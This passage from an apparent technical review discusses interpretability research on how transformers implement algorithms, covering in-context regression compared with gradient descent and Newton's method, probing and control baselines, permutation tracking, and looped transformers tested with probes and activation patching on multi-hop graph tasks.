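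The exponential trend against gradient descent follows from the linear trend against Newton's method, because each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps (exactly, when started from $\alpha I$). The two methods also matched the network almost equally well. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.980 for Newton's method and 0.974 for gradient descent after about 200 steps, so the case for Newton's method rests on the step counts.

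Fu and colleagues also tested ill-conditioned data, in which examples vary far more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is slow on such data because a step size small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching factor of $S$. The number of steps Newton's method needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

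The examples had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions changed with each input so that the network could not learn a fixed correction. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. The transformer still did well with 12 layers and matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as on ordinary data. Newton's method would cover 2,000 gradient steps in 11 iterations if it started from $\alpha I$, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. It needs more when it starts from $\alpha S$ because that start squares the condition number.

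The layers also converged about as fast as BFGS, which estimates the inverse from successive gradients, so Newton's method was not the only fit. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

### How many steps fit into one layer

Fu and colleagues found that some layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, and concluded that those layers must be doing something more sophisticated than gradient descent. That conclusion follows only if a single layer can't perform hundreds of gradient steps.

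A hand-built network shows that a layer can do at least a certain amount of computation, but it doesn't give an upper limit. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer that performs one gradient step. For each iteration of Newton's method, an earlier construction that Fu and colleagues cite used 13 layers. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) needed two layers of linear attention in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, and Fu and colleagues needed one full transformer layer. Their trained network seems to do about three iterations per layer, more than any of these designs.

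Fu and colleagues also cite proofs that gradient methods can't converge much faster than they do. Those proofs bound the progress a method can make per gradient, but not how many gradients a layer can compute.

For linear attention alone, a limit follows from counting multiplications. Each layer multiplies three of its input values together, so it can at most triple the degree of the polynomial that relates its output to the numbers in the prompt. The prediction after $k$ gradient steps is a polynomial of degree $2k + 1$. With $L$ layers and a step size fixed in advance, an exact match therefore requires

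$$2k + 1 \le 3^L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le \frac{3^L - 1}{2}$$

One layer can do at most one gradient step, which fits what von Oswald and colleagues found. But two layers might do four steps, and eight might do 3,280, which is more than gradient descent needed on the ill-conditioned data. Because this limit grows exponentially with depth, a network that makes exponential progress could still be computing gradient descent's estimates. For Newton's method, the same count allows at most about 1.6 iterations per layer on average. This limit doesn't apply to the network with three iterations per layer, because its softmax and the small networks between its attention layers aren't polynomials.

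Comparing the network with conjugate gradient gives a firmer result. This method also computes one gradient per step, but combines it with the earlier ones to lower the squared error as much as possible. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, it took about 7 steps to match layer 6 and 12 to 18 to match layer 7. By layer 7, the network was therefore ahead of any method that computes one gradient per layer and combines the results. This is good evidence that the network doesn't take one gradient step per layer, though its lead is far smaller than the comparison with 200 steps of plain gradient descent suggests.

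How progress changes from layer to layer may be more useful for telling the methods apart than total progress. If every layer did the same number of gradient steps, even a large number, each would cut the error in a given direction by the same factor, whereas Newton's method cuts it by a larger factor each time. Fu and colleagues found that progress accelerated from layer 3 to layer 8, but this rules out gradient descent only if later layers don't perform more steps than earlier ones. That isn't guaranteed in an ordinary transformer, which has different weights in each layer. Even looped models, which reuse the same weights, can change their pace when following paths through graphs.

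A layer that jumps from step 8 to step 16 may also not be running gradient descent at all. By the definition of an algorithm as a state and an update rule, gradient descent's state is $w$, and its rule takes one step. A network that doubles the number of steps each time must also store something else, such as $M$, because the current estimate doesn't determine how far to jump next. In the construction by Fu and colleagues, the network stores the product $M x_i$ at each example's position. Finding those products and showing that later layers use them would be better evidence for Newton's method than the rate alone.

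Another approach is to have transformers write out the coefficients over several steps instead of giving only the final prediction, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) does. If each written estimate is one step of the algorithm, the first three errors in the one-coefficient example would be 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for gradient descent, and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.656 for Newton's method.

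### One update rule with two names

More recent work suggests that part of the disagreement is over what to call the algorithm. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues trained linear-attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. They simplified the trained weights until they had an explicit update rule, which reproduced the activations at every layer with little error. For linear regression, this rule is the same as GD++.

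In each layer, the rule evens out how much the example inputs vary in different directions and takes a step much like gradient descent using the adjusted inputs. Suppose the inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in another. With the constants from the paper's convergence proof, one update reduces this ratio to about 6.7 and a second to about 4.5. Once the ratio is close to 1, the error shrinks roughly quadratically, as with Newton's method. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

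Von Oswald and colleagues called this rule a variant of gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues consider it closer to Newton's method, partly because it works by evening out the inputs. They also object that gradient descent searches for coefficients, and nothing in the training refers to coefficients. This second objection is weaker, because a network can carry out gradient descent without representing $w$ explicitly, as the hand-built layer does. But both groups have found the same update rule, and therefore the same algorithm, for these networks. The rule has a gradient-like step and converges at a Newton-like rate, so it is not exactly either method.

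*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still sums up most earlier findings as basically gradient descent. It calls this natural because attention computes products of its inputs, which a gradient step needs. But Newton's update, $2M - MSM$, also uses only products and sums, so this reason does not favour either method.

### Other tests, and pretrained language models

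In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a prompt so that a chosen method would predict a chosen wrong value, then gave the same prompt to a transformer. A transformer that runs that method should make the same mistake, so the test doesn't involve counting steps.

Prompts designed to make one step of gradient descent predict a chosen value also made single-layer linear transformers predict it. The same prompts made standard transformers' predictions worse but did not produce the chosen value, which is strong evidence that these models don't perform just one step. Transformers and ordinary least squares gave very different predictions on prompts that misled the transformers, and they disagreed more when the chosen value was further from the correct one.

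Gradient descent and Newton's method both give the least-squares solution when they converge, so this second result counts against either as a complete description if the network has run it to convergence. But extreme examples may prevent convergence, because they make $S$ larger and both methods can diverge if $\alpha$ is too large for $S$. A network whose step size suits its training data could therefore be running either method and still disagree with least squares on such prompts.

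Anwar and colleagues also found that prompts designed for one transformer often failed on another that differed only in its random initialization. The prompts transferred well among models with three or six layers, but less well as models got larger. Large models may therefore not all use the same algorithm, and if they don't, a result from one trained network would not establish which algorithm another uses. Anwar and colleagues caution that the differences could also come from different parameters within one algorithm.

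All these networks were small and were trained only on regression. Separately, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that attention is mathematically similar to a gradient update, and argued that a language model given examples in its prompt behaves much as if it had been fine-tuned on them (trained further, with changes to its weights). This is a different use of "gradient descent", because the updates would apply to the language model's own weights instead of a small vector $w$.

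In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from actual gradient descent, and they concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. They also criticised the earlier evidence for relying on models trained specifically to learn from examples and on hand-built weights unlike those of real language models.

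Similar doubts apply even to regression. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether results from simplified models carry over to standard transformers, which have softmax and extra processing between attention layers. Training may also fail to find a precise algorithm even where suitable weights exist. Fu and colleagues partly address the first concern because they used a standard transformer, but they measured its rate of progress, while the explicit update rule comes from linear attention.

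## Probing for an algorithm's variables

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a record of settled nodes that Bellman-Ford doesn't have, and Newton's method keeps a matrix that gradient descent doesn't have. One way to tell such algorithms apart is to train a probe to recover the extra variable from a network's activations. Success shows only that the variable can be recovered, not that the network computed or uses it.

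### Variables that a network holds but does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number after converting it to another base. The input gives the number $N$, the base $B$ and the digit position $D$, and the answer is

$$\lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 then leaves a remainder of 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, the quotient, the rounded quotient and the remainder, in that order.

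The transformers answered 99.83% of new questions correctly, and linear probes found all four values. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the probes scored 1.00 for the power, 0.96 for both versions of the quotient and 0.94 for the answer. The power was easiest to read at the first layer, the quotient two layers later and the answer at the last layer, which is the order in the formula. Taken alone, these results suggest that the network runs the formula.

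The probes had found the power and the quotient at the token for $D$. To test what the output positions read from that token, Darade and Thorat replaced it with what those positions would have read on a different input. If the quotient reached the output this way, using an input with a different $N$ should have changed the answer, but changing $N$ or $B$ had no effect. When the inputs differed in $D$, the network gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take only the digit position from this token. The network might still compute a quotient at the output positions, where $N$, $B$ and $D$ arrive by mostly separate routes, but it does not use the quotient that the probes found.

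Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap in networks that match brackets. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could estimate the depth, the number of open brackets, but deleting the directions the probes relied on barely changed the networks' accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points.

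This doesn't quite prove that the networks ignore depth. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the same information helps to direct the attention, so the deletion may have missed the place where it matters. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) makes the clearer case, because its tests included properties that the task does not need, and probes could still extract these with high accuracy.

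### Control labels and other baselines

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to compute random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label.

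A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

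*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control labels make the task rather artificial. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same random label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Controls for an algorithm's variables need to match the shortcuts available to the probe, such as using the step number. For example, the number of nodes that Dijkstra's algorithm has settled depends only on the step, so a probe could predict it without any information about the graph.

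*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut in language models that write out their reasoning, where a probe can predict labels from the position in the reasoning alone. It shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position and trains a second probe on the shuffled labels. A probe that uses only position does equally well on real and shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real labels must come from something else.

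Training a probe on random labels can show whether it is able to memorise, but not whether it computes the variable itself, as the linear probe in the addition example did with $a+b+c$. That probe would fail on random labels because no linear formula fits them, so its selectivity would be excellent. A more useful baseline here is to train the probe on the raw inputs. It would predict $a+b+c$ perfectly from those too, so its success on the activations would be no evidence that the network had computed anything.

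Darade and Thorat ran this baseline and got scores of 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so their linear probes could not have calculated either one from the raw inputs. They also probed the same networks before training, with random weights, and found that much of the information was already there. Random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can often combine the mixtures into something close to its target. At the token for $D$, training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for the power, but at most 33% for the quotient. Most of the quotient's score of 0.96 therefore does not come from anything the network learned.

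### Probing where the candidates differ

Better controls don't help if both candidate algorithms contain the variable. Researchers then need to choose a variable that takes different values in each. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) did this with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a vector as they go. The networks worked out expressions such as

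$$5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)$$

To evaluate 5 − (2 − 3), a recursive strategy finishes the innermost bracket first, so after reading the 3 it has the value −1 and keeps the 5 for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression and flips signs where the brackets require it, so after reading the 3 its total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Linear probes predicted both sequences of values from the best network's activations. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive values. This is decent evidence against the recursive strategy, because the probes had the same form and used the same activations in both cases.

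The probing results are weaker evidence for the cumulative strategy. The cumulative probes did very well on left-branching expressions, such as (5 − 2) − 3, and poorly on right-branching ones, such as 5 − (2 − 3). But both strategies go through the same values, 5, 3 and 0, on the left-branching example, so the probes did best on expressions that can't distinguish the strategies. The paper concludes that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

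### Comparing trained networks with compiled ones

Researchers who probe a trained network usually have no second network that is known to run the candidate algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati made one by compiling Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search into the weights of a graph neural network that uses attention. In the smallest version of Bellman-Ford, each node's vector has four numbers: the node's distance estimate, a flag for whether the algorithm has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. In each round, the node uses attention to select the neighbour that offers the shortest route, considering only neighbours that the algorithm has reached. It then updates its distance and predecessor to match. If the algorithm has reached none of its neighbours, the node keeps its old values. The whole network has only about 500 parameters.

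They then trained networks of the same general design on the CLRS benchmark. Networks trained without traces averaged 98.74% accuracy for breadth-first search and 90.14% for Bellman-Ford. With traces, the averages were 94.82% and 86.59%, although these figures combine runs with slightly different settings. Since the networks got most answers right without being shown an algorithm's intermediate values, high accuracy is no reason to expect those values in their internal states.

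Networks trained on traces have decoders that predict the algorithm's variables at every step, much as a probe would. These predictions were good only early in the run, even for breadth-first search, where nearly all the final answers were correct. The trained networks' attention was only slightly similar to the compiled version's in the early rounds, and became less similar after that. Saldyt and Kambhampati used both measures to score how faithful each network was to the original algorithm, and found no strong relationship between faithfulness and accuracy.

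The attention result is weak evidence about which algorithm the networks run, because the compiled weights are only one of many implementations of Bellman-Ford. A network with very different attention could still compute the same distance estimates. The trace predictions matter more, because the distances and flags are part of the algorithm's state. But Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that the decoding may be at fault. A network that gets almost every breadth-first search right has plausibly kept track of which nodes it has reached, perhaps in a form that its decoder can't extract.

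A probe on the node vectors would also miss any part of the algorithm that the decoder carries out. In the standard design, edge lengths affect the attention weight a node gives each neighbour but are not included in the neighbour's message, so it is unclear where the network would add up distances. Some decoders receive the edge lengths again, add a term for each edge to a term for a node, and take a maximum. With the signs flipped, these are the operations for relaxing an edge, so the decoder could do some of Bellman-Ford's work.

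Saldyt and Kambhampati added edge lengths to what the nodes receive. Average accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.59% to 90.67%, but the best network barely improved, from 92.24% to 92.72%. The best networks apparently already used the lengths in another way, either through attention or in the decoder.

Mirjanić and colleagues compared a network's final answers with those of correct Bellman-Ford and three faulty versions of it, including one that looks only at single edge weights instead of whole routes. The network agreed most with the correct algorithm. However, nearly all of its wrong predecessor pointers had been right at an earlier step, typically before it had to choose between two routes of similar length. Bellman-Ford can't make this kind of mistake because it never gives up a shortest route once it has found one, but the difference is visible only in the network's intermediate steps.

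### Two ways to track a permutation

Probes gave a clearer result for the language models that Li and colleagues trained to track reshuffled objects. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four reshuffles:

1. Swap the first two.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Move the first object to the end.
4. Swap the first two.

Applying the four reshuffles to ABC one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CAB and finally ACB. The hierarchical method, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, merges neighbouring reshuffles instead. The first layer merges 1 and 2 into a single reshuffle that moves the first object to the end, and merges 3 and 4 into one that swaps the first and last objects. The second layer merges these two results, which take ABC to BCA and then to ACB. The model does this at every position in parallel, so after $l$ layers each position covers up to $2^l$ reshuffles.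 Most of its intermediate values are reshuffles, not arrangements of the objects.

The other method starts with parity. A swap is odd, while moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so it is even. The list contains three odd reshuffles, so the result is odd and must be BAC, ACB or CBA. Parity depends on the number of odd reshuffles, not their order, so a few early layers can compute it for all positions. The model then computes the rest hierarchically. If C is in the middle, for example, the answer must be ACB. Li and colleagues don't specify exactly how the models merge this remaining information, and different models seem to divide the arrangements differently.

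To see how information moves through the layers, Li and colleagues patched activations between two sequences that differ only in the first reshuffle. They overwrote every position from the first up to some later one, then checked whether the final answer changed to match.

With the four reshuffles above, the hierarchical method makes a definite prediction. Before the first layer, it is enough to overwrite position 1. After the first layer, the last position is about to read the merged pair at position 2, so the experimenter has to overwrite positions 1 and 2. After the second layer, the last position already has everything, and only overwriting all four will work. For eight reshuffles, the predictions are:

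| Method | Arrangement probe | Parity probe | Positions to overwrite after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Succeeds at one more position per layer | No faster than the arrangement probe | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hierarchical | Reach doubles with each layer | No faster than the arrangement probe | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity first | Reach doubles with each layer | Succeeds everywhere after a few layers | 1, 2, 4, 8 if the two answers have the same parity; all 8 once the model has computed parity if they don't |

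The arrangement probes ruled out the one-at-a-time method but couldn't separate the other two, because both predict doubling. The parity probes did separate them, because they succeeded from the early layers onwards in some models, while in others they failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last. Around the second layer of the parity-first models, a probe for the arrangement of three objects gave the correct arrangement a probability of about 1/3. Parity alone would give this result, since three of the six arrangements share each parity.

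A failed linear probe is by itself weak evidence that a model doesn't represent parity, because the model might store it in a nonlinear form. The patching experiments don't depend on how parity is stored. In the models where the parity probe succeeded early, overwriting only some positions at later layers shifted the answer towards the right arrangement but left it with the wrong parity. In the other models, pairs with the same parity and pairs with opposite parity gave the same doubling pattern. Probing and patching divided the models into the same two groups.

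The attention patterns agreed as well. For three objects, one attention head (a part of a layer with its own attention weights) in the parity-first models favoured odd reshuffles at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the hierarchical models, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths. Li and colleagues could also make a model learn the parity-first method by training it on parity first, even when they started from a pretrained model that otherwise tended to learn the hierarchical one.

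The hierarchical models also did better on longer sequences when Li and colleagues trained five models on sequences of increasing length. All five had perfect accuracy at 25 reshuffles, but the two hierarchical models generalized to 50 while the three parity-first models did not.

These probes worked because when each variable becomes available depends on the algorithm. The arrangement probe tested how quickly solved positions accumulate, and the parity probe tested for a value that only one of the two remaining methods computes separately and early. The same probes can't distinguish hierarchical methods that group the reshuffles differently but progress at the same rate. The attention in the hierarchical models looked like several overlapping trees, so their grouping may well be less tidy than in the example.

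### When a network tracks only part of the state

Parity narrows down the arrangement without determining it. Zhang and Li (2026) found other variables like this in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*. One of their tasks used the 12 even rearrangements of four objects. These fall into three classes of four, and the class of the final result depends on which rearrangements were applied but not on their order. Between positions 17 and 100, a transformer picked the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the four members of the class. Linear probes could read the class from its activations but did little better than chance at identifying the member.

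A probe for the full arrangement could score about 25%, three times chance, by detecting only the class. Someone who probes only for the arrangement could easily mistake this for noisy tracking of it. A score close to one divided by the size of a class is a reason to probe for the class instead.

The kind of class is also evidence about whether a network works one step at a time or merges segments. A network that tracks only where object A is can update this position after each reshuffle, but it can't merge two halves of a sequence. If the first half takes A to third place, and the record of the second half shows only where an object in first place ends up, the network can't work out where A finishes. Zhang and Li prove that every class system that allows merging also allows step-by-step updates, but not the reverse.

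In Zhang and Li's survey, standard transformers only tracked classes that can be merged. This fits the hierarchical method but doesn't establish it, because a step-by-step method could use the same classes. Recurrent networks gave a more decisive result. Six of them, trained on the even rearrangements of five objects, went through a stage where they tracked the locations of two objects and guessed the rest, with an accuracy of about 1/3. Zhang and Li took the part of the network's state that lay along the few directions encoding the two locations and copied it from one run into another. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the copied locations, so the networks were using the variable that the probe had found. Classes defined by the locations of two objects can't be merged, which rules out merging as the way these networks updated their record.

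## Whether one loop is one step of an algorithm

It is easiest to test whether each loop of a looped transformer performs one step of an algorithm on a task where every correct intermediate value is known. Two studies from 2026 use graphs in which each node has one outgoing and one incoming edge. The network has to name the node reached by following $H$ edges, or hops, from a start node $s$. The edges define a permutation $\pi$ that takes each node to the next, so the answer is $\pi^H(s)$. "Hop 3" is short for the node $\pi^3(s)$.

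### Five ways to follow a path

The obvious algorithm keeps a current node and replaces it with the next node once per loop. A network could also follow several edges per loop, since a block with several layers can look up one edge in each layer.

Repeated doubling works differently. Every node $v$ stores a pointer $p(v)$, which at first leads to the next node. In each round, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer of the node it leads to:

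$$p(v) \leftarrow p(p(v))$$

The pointers then lead 2, 4 and 8 nodes ahead, so three rounds are enough for eight hops. (Newton's method converges faster than gradient descent through the same kind of doubling.) For six hops, the algorithm combines a two-hop pointer with a four-hop pointer.

If the graph is a single cycle of $N$ nodes, a network can also walk backward, because $H$ hops forward lead to the same node as $N-H$ hops backward. Finally, a deep network might reach the answer by a computation that has no regular step.

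| Candidate | Nodes on the way to hop 8 (16-node cycle) | When they appear |
|---|---|---|
| One hop per loop | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Hop $h$ after loop $h$ |
| Two hops per loop | 2, 4, 6 (odd hops perhaps inside a loop) | Hop $2t$ after loop $t$ |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4 | Hop $2^k$ after $k$ rounds |
| Backward walk | 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | One per loop |
| No fixed step | Any or none | At any layer |

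Doubling goes through some of the same nodes as the one-hop walk, including hop 4, so finding hop 4 inside a network doesn't show which one the network uses. Doubling skips hop 3 on the way to hop 8, so finding hop 3 can count against doubling, but only if the probe finds it at the position where the answer comes out. Hop 3 also appears elsewhere in a network that uses doubling, because after one round the pointer stored at hop 1 leads to hop 3.

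Doubling is a serious candidate because ordinary transformers seem to learn it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a similar task on strings of letters, in which each hop goes to the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and then to the letter after it. The paper proves that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops. Trained networks with four, five and six layers learned up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, and their attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof.

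But ordinary transformers can also learn to go one hop at a time, looking up entities layer by layer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) covers questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the teacher of the sister of Ann?" Changing the entity reached after one hop had the strongest effect in the first layer, and changing the entity reached after two hops mainly had an effect in the second and third.

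### A staircase of intermediate nodes

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cycles of 16 nodes, with the edges in random order and questions of 1 to 15 hops. The training loss used only the last layer's predictions, so it didn't specify what earlier layers should hold. They compared a network that looped a four-layer block eight times with an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, which performs the same number of layer computations but has about eight times as many parameters.

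They trained a linear probe for each hop after every layer, at the position just before the answer. They counted a hop as readable when a probe's selectivity, measured against a control with shuffled labels, reached 0.5. Probes on an untrained network performed at chance.

In one run of the looped network on four-hop questions, hops 1 to 4 became readable at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. If each loop had completed exactly one hop, they would have become readable at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. The first hop was one loop late, but the network had caught up by the fourth. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase.

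The number of hops per loop changed with the number of loops. On eight-hop questions, the network with eight loops took roughly one hop per loop, again starting slowly and taking two hops in one of the later loops. A two-layer block looped 16 times also took about one hop per loop in two of three runs, and had finished by loop 12. An eight-layer block looped four times fitted several hops into single loops and reached the answer in the last one. The networks go through the nodes in order, but they don't cover a fixed number per loop, so a loop isn't a natural unit of this computation.

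In most runs, the probes found the hops that doubling skips, which is good evidence against doubling at the answer position. One 16-loop run is harder to explain, because it answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable. Doubling along the path doesn't fit this run either, since that would pass through hops 2 and 4. But the doubling could happen at the tokens that describe the edges, with the answer position copying the finished eight-hop pointer at the end. A probe at the answer position would then find no intermediate hops. Probes at the edge tokens could test this.

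The ordinary 32-layer transformer failed in all five runs at the learning rate that suited the looped network, but succeeded in four of five at a lower rate. In one of the successful runs, hops 1 to 4 first became readable at layers 26, 28, 29 and 30. In another run, hop 1 became readable at layer 17, and in a third, the answer became readable one layer before hop 3.

This late burst is compatible with a step-by-step algorithm, although it looks very unlike a staircase. If each layer looked up one edge, we would expect roughly this pattern of four hops in five layers, in the right order. It is unclear what the first 25 layers do, because the probes covered only one position. A staircase also doesn't require looping. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 of the ordinary network to predict the answer, it solved the task in two of five runs and spread the hops over its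 depth, though unevenly.

The test for backward walking used 12-hop questions, which take only four hops going backward. In one run of the 16-loop network, probes found all twelve nodes of the forward route, each with a peak selectivity of at least 0.92. For the three nodes on the backward route, selectivity never exceeded 0.29. This shows that the network went forward in this run. But the test covered only the 16-loop network, which has enough loops to take one hop in each. The eight-loop network also answers 15-hop questions, either by taking about two hops per loop or by taking a single step backward.

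Results on larger cycles don't settle whether the network relied on walking backward on smaller ones. In a 32-node cycle, the backward route is never shorter for questions of up to 15 hops. With eight loops, the best of three runs solved questions of up to six hops, and the other two got no further than one hop. The network may have done poorly only because larger graphs are harder to learn.

### Moving a state from one run to another

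Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network relies on the nodes that the probes found. They ran a six-hop question, stopped after a certain loop, and replaced the vectors at the answer position and the first answer digit with those from a donor run that had the same graph but a different start node. In two of the three runs they highlight, the network always gave the donor's answer if the swap came after loop 2 or later. In the third, this happened only from loop 6 onwards.

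The later loops clearly depend on the copied vectors, but this is limited evidence for a walk because the two runs share a graph. The network would give the donor's answer whether the copied vectors held the donor's current node, only its start node, or only the finished answer. A network that used doubling could therefore also pass this test.

A stricter test uses a donor with a different graph and the same start node. If the copied vectors hold the current node after four hops, the network should take the last two hops on its own graph and end at a node that neither graph alone would lead to. In one of the five eight-loop runs, the share of these mixed answers rose to 19% when the swap came after loop 5. In the other four, the share was no higher than chance, and the 16-loop network never passed the test.

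This failure has several possible explanations. The expected answer assumes exactly one hop per loop, but the probes had already found that the network starts late. The vectors might also identify the next edge by its place in the prompt, which would be useless in a prompt with a different graph. Or the network might repair its state after the swap. When Zhang and colleagues moved states between runs of looped networks that compute running products, one network kept at least 97% of the transplanted values, and another went back to its own values 99% of the time. Still, the stricter test directly checks the update rule "replace the current node with the next one", and the walking networks mostly fail it.

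A similar test worked almost perfectly on another task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to run Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a few possible states and reads one symbol at a time. A table gives its next state and output for each combination of state and symbol. The prompt contains the table and up to 32 symbols, and the network runs one loop per symbol. The state after symbol $k$ first became readable at loop $k$.

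Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that had the same table and the same symbols from the ninth onwards, but left the machine in different states after the eighth. They copied a single vector, at position 8 after loop 8, from one run into the other. In all ten networks, and for all 237 pairs where the swap should have made a difference, the states and outputs at all 24 later steps matched what the machine would produce from the copied state.

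This result counts against merging. A network that merged neighbouring segments, doubling their length with every loop, would have finished all 32 positions by loop 5, so a swap after loop 8 would be too late to change the later answers. This test is also much harder to pass by accident than one that scores only the final answer.

Even here, where the network advances one step per loop, the steps overlap. Zhou and colleagues took networks that had learned to keep their answers and froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first became readable. Accuracy at the last position dropped from 100% to about 5%, but freezing each vector four loops later didn't lower it. So the network keeps changing a vector for a few loops after a probe can read the right state from it, and later positions need those changes.

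### Training sets the pace

In Zhang and colleagues' networks for running products, the solved positions formed a block that grew from the left. For sequences of reshuffles of four objects, its speed almost exactly matched what training demanded:

| Loops allowed for $n$ positions | Positions needed per loop | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
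| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

Other tasks followed the rule less closely. Networks that tracked whether a sum was odd or even never went slower than about one position per loop, however many loops they had. Retraining a network with a different number of loops changed its speed. For example, one network went from solving one position per loop to two when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with fewer loops.

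When a network is trained with one loop per step, finding one step per loop mostly reflects the training schedule. Zhou and colleagues' networks had such a schedule, since training on shorter inputs required the state at position $k$ to be correct by the end of loop $k$. The schedule allowed the state to be correct earlier, so it doesn't by itself explain why the networks didn't use merging.

A better test is to vary the length of the input and count the loops until the last answer settles. If the count stays the same, the network has a shortcut. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the network is probably merging segments, and if it grows in proportion to the length, the network is working through the positions in order. Zhang and colleagues found proportional growth. They also corrupted the state at one position after a chosen loop, which affected only later positions that the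 network had not yet solved. The boundary between unaffected and affected positions moved to the right at the same speed as the edge of the solved block.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the serial method to weight sharing. Networks with separate weights for every layer and the same total number of parameters did worse on longer inputs, and on one of the tasks they learned nothing. However, the researchers rely on earlier work for the claim that ordinary transformers merge segments on such tasks.

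Wu and colleagues found that the pace can differ even under the same budget. They trained a two-layer block on ten-node graphs with questions of up to eight hops, supervising only the answer after the last loop. The graphs were random permutations with cycles of many lengths, so the network could not use walking backward as a shortcut. They then applied the network's output layer after every loop and recorded the most common answer on eight-hop questions.

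In five of twelve separately trained networks with the same eight-loop design, this answer moved one node per loop. In two others, it moved two nodes per loop, reached the target early and stayed there. In the remaining five, it moved irregularly, and in one of these it jumped seven nodes in a single loop.

With six loops, three of five runs moved two nodes at a time. Another changed pace partway. Working back from the correct final answer, it went through hops 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Nearly all of the seventeen runs passed through hop 3, 6 or 7, which doubling would skip. But these hops are the most common answers over thousands of questions, so a run may have taken other routes on individual questions.

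A network that applies the same weights in every loop can still change pace, taking two hops in one loop and one hop in a later loop. If an algorithm is defined as a state and an update rule, the update rule is the whole block, which never changes, and the state includes whatever determines how many hops the block takes. The state therefore includes more than the current node.

### Steering a loop

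Wu and colleagues tried to control the pace from outside. They took the run that changed pace, let it answer an eight-hop question in its usual six loops, and then ran one extra loop. Without any intervention, the extra loop moved the answer to the next node 48.2% of the time. They then trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the state before that loop, while keeping the network's block $F$ fixed:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6))$$

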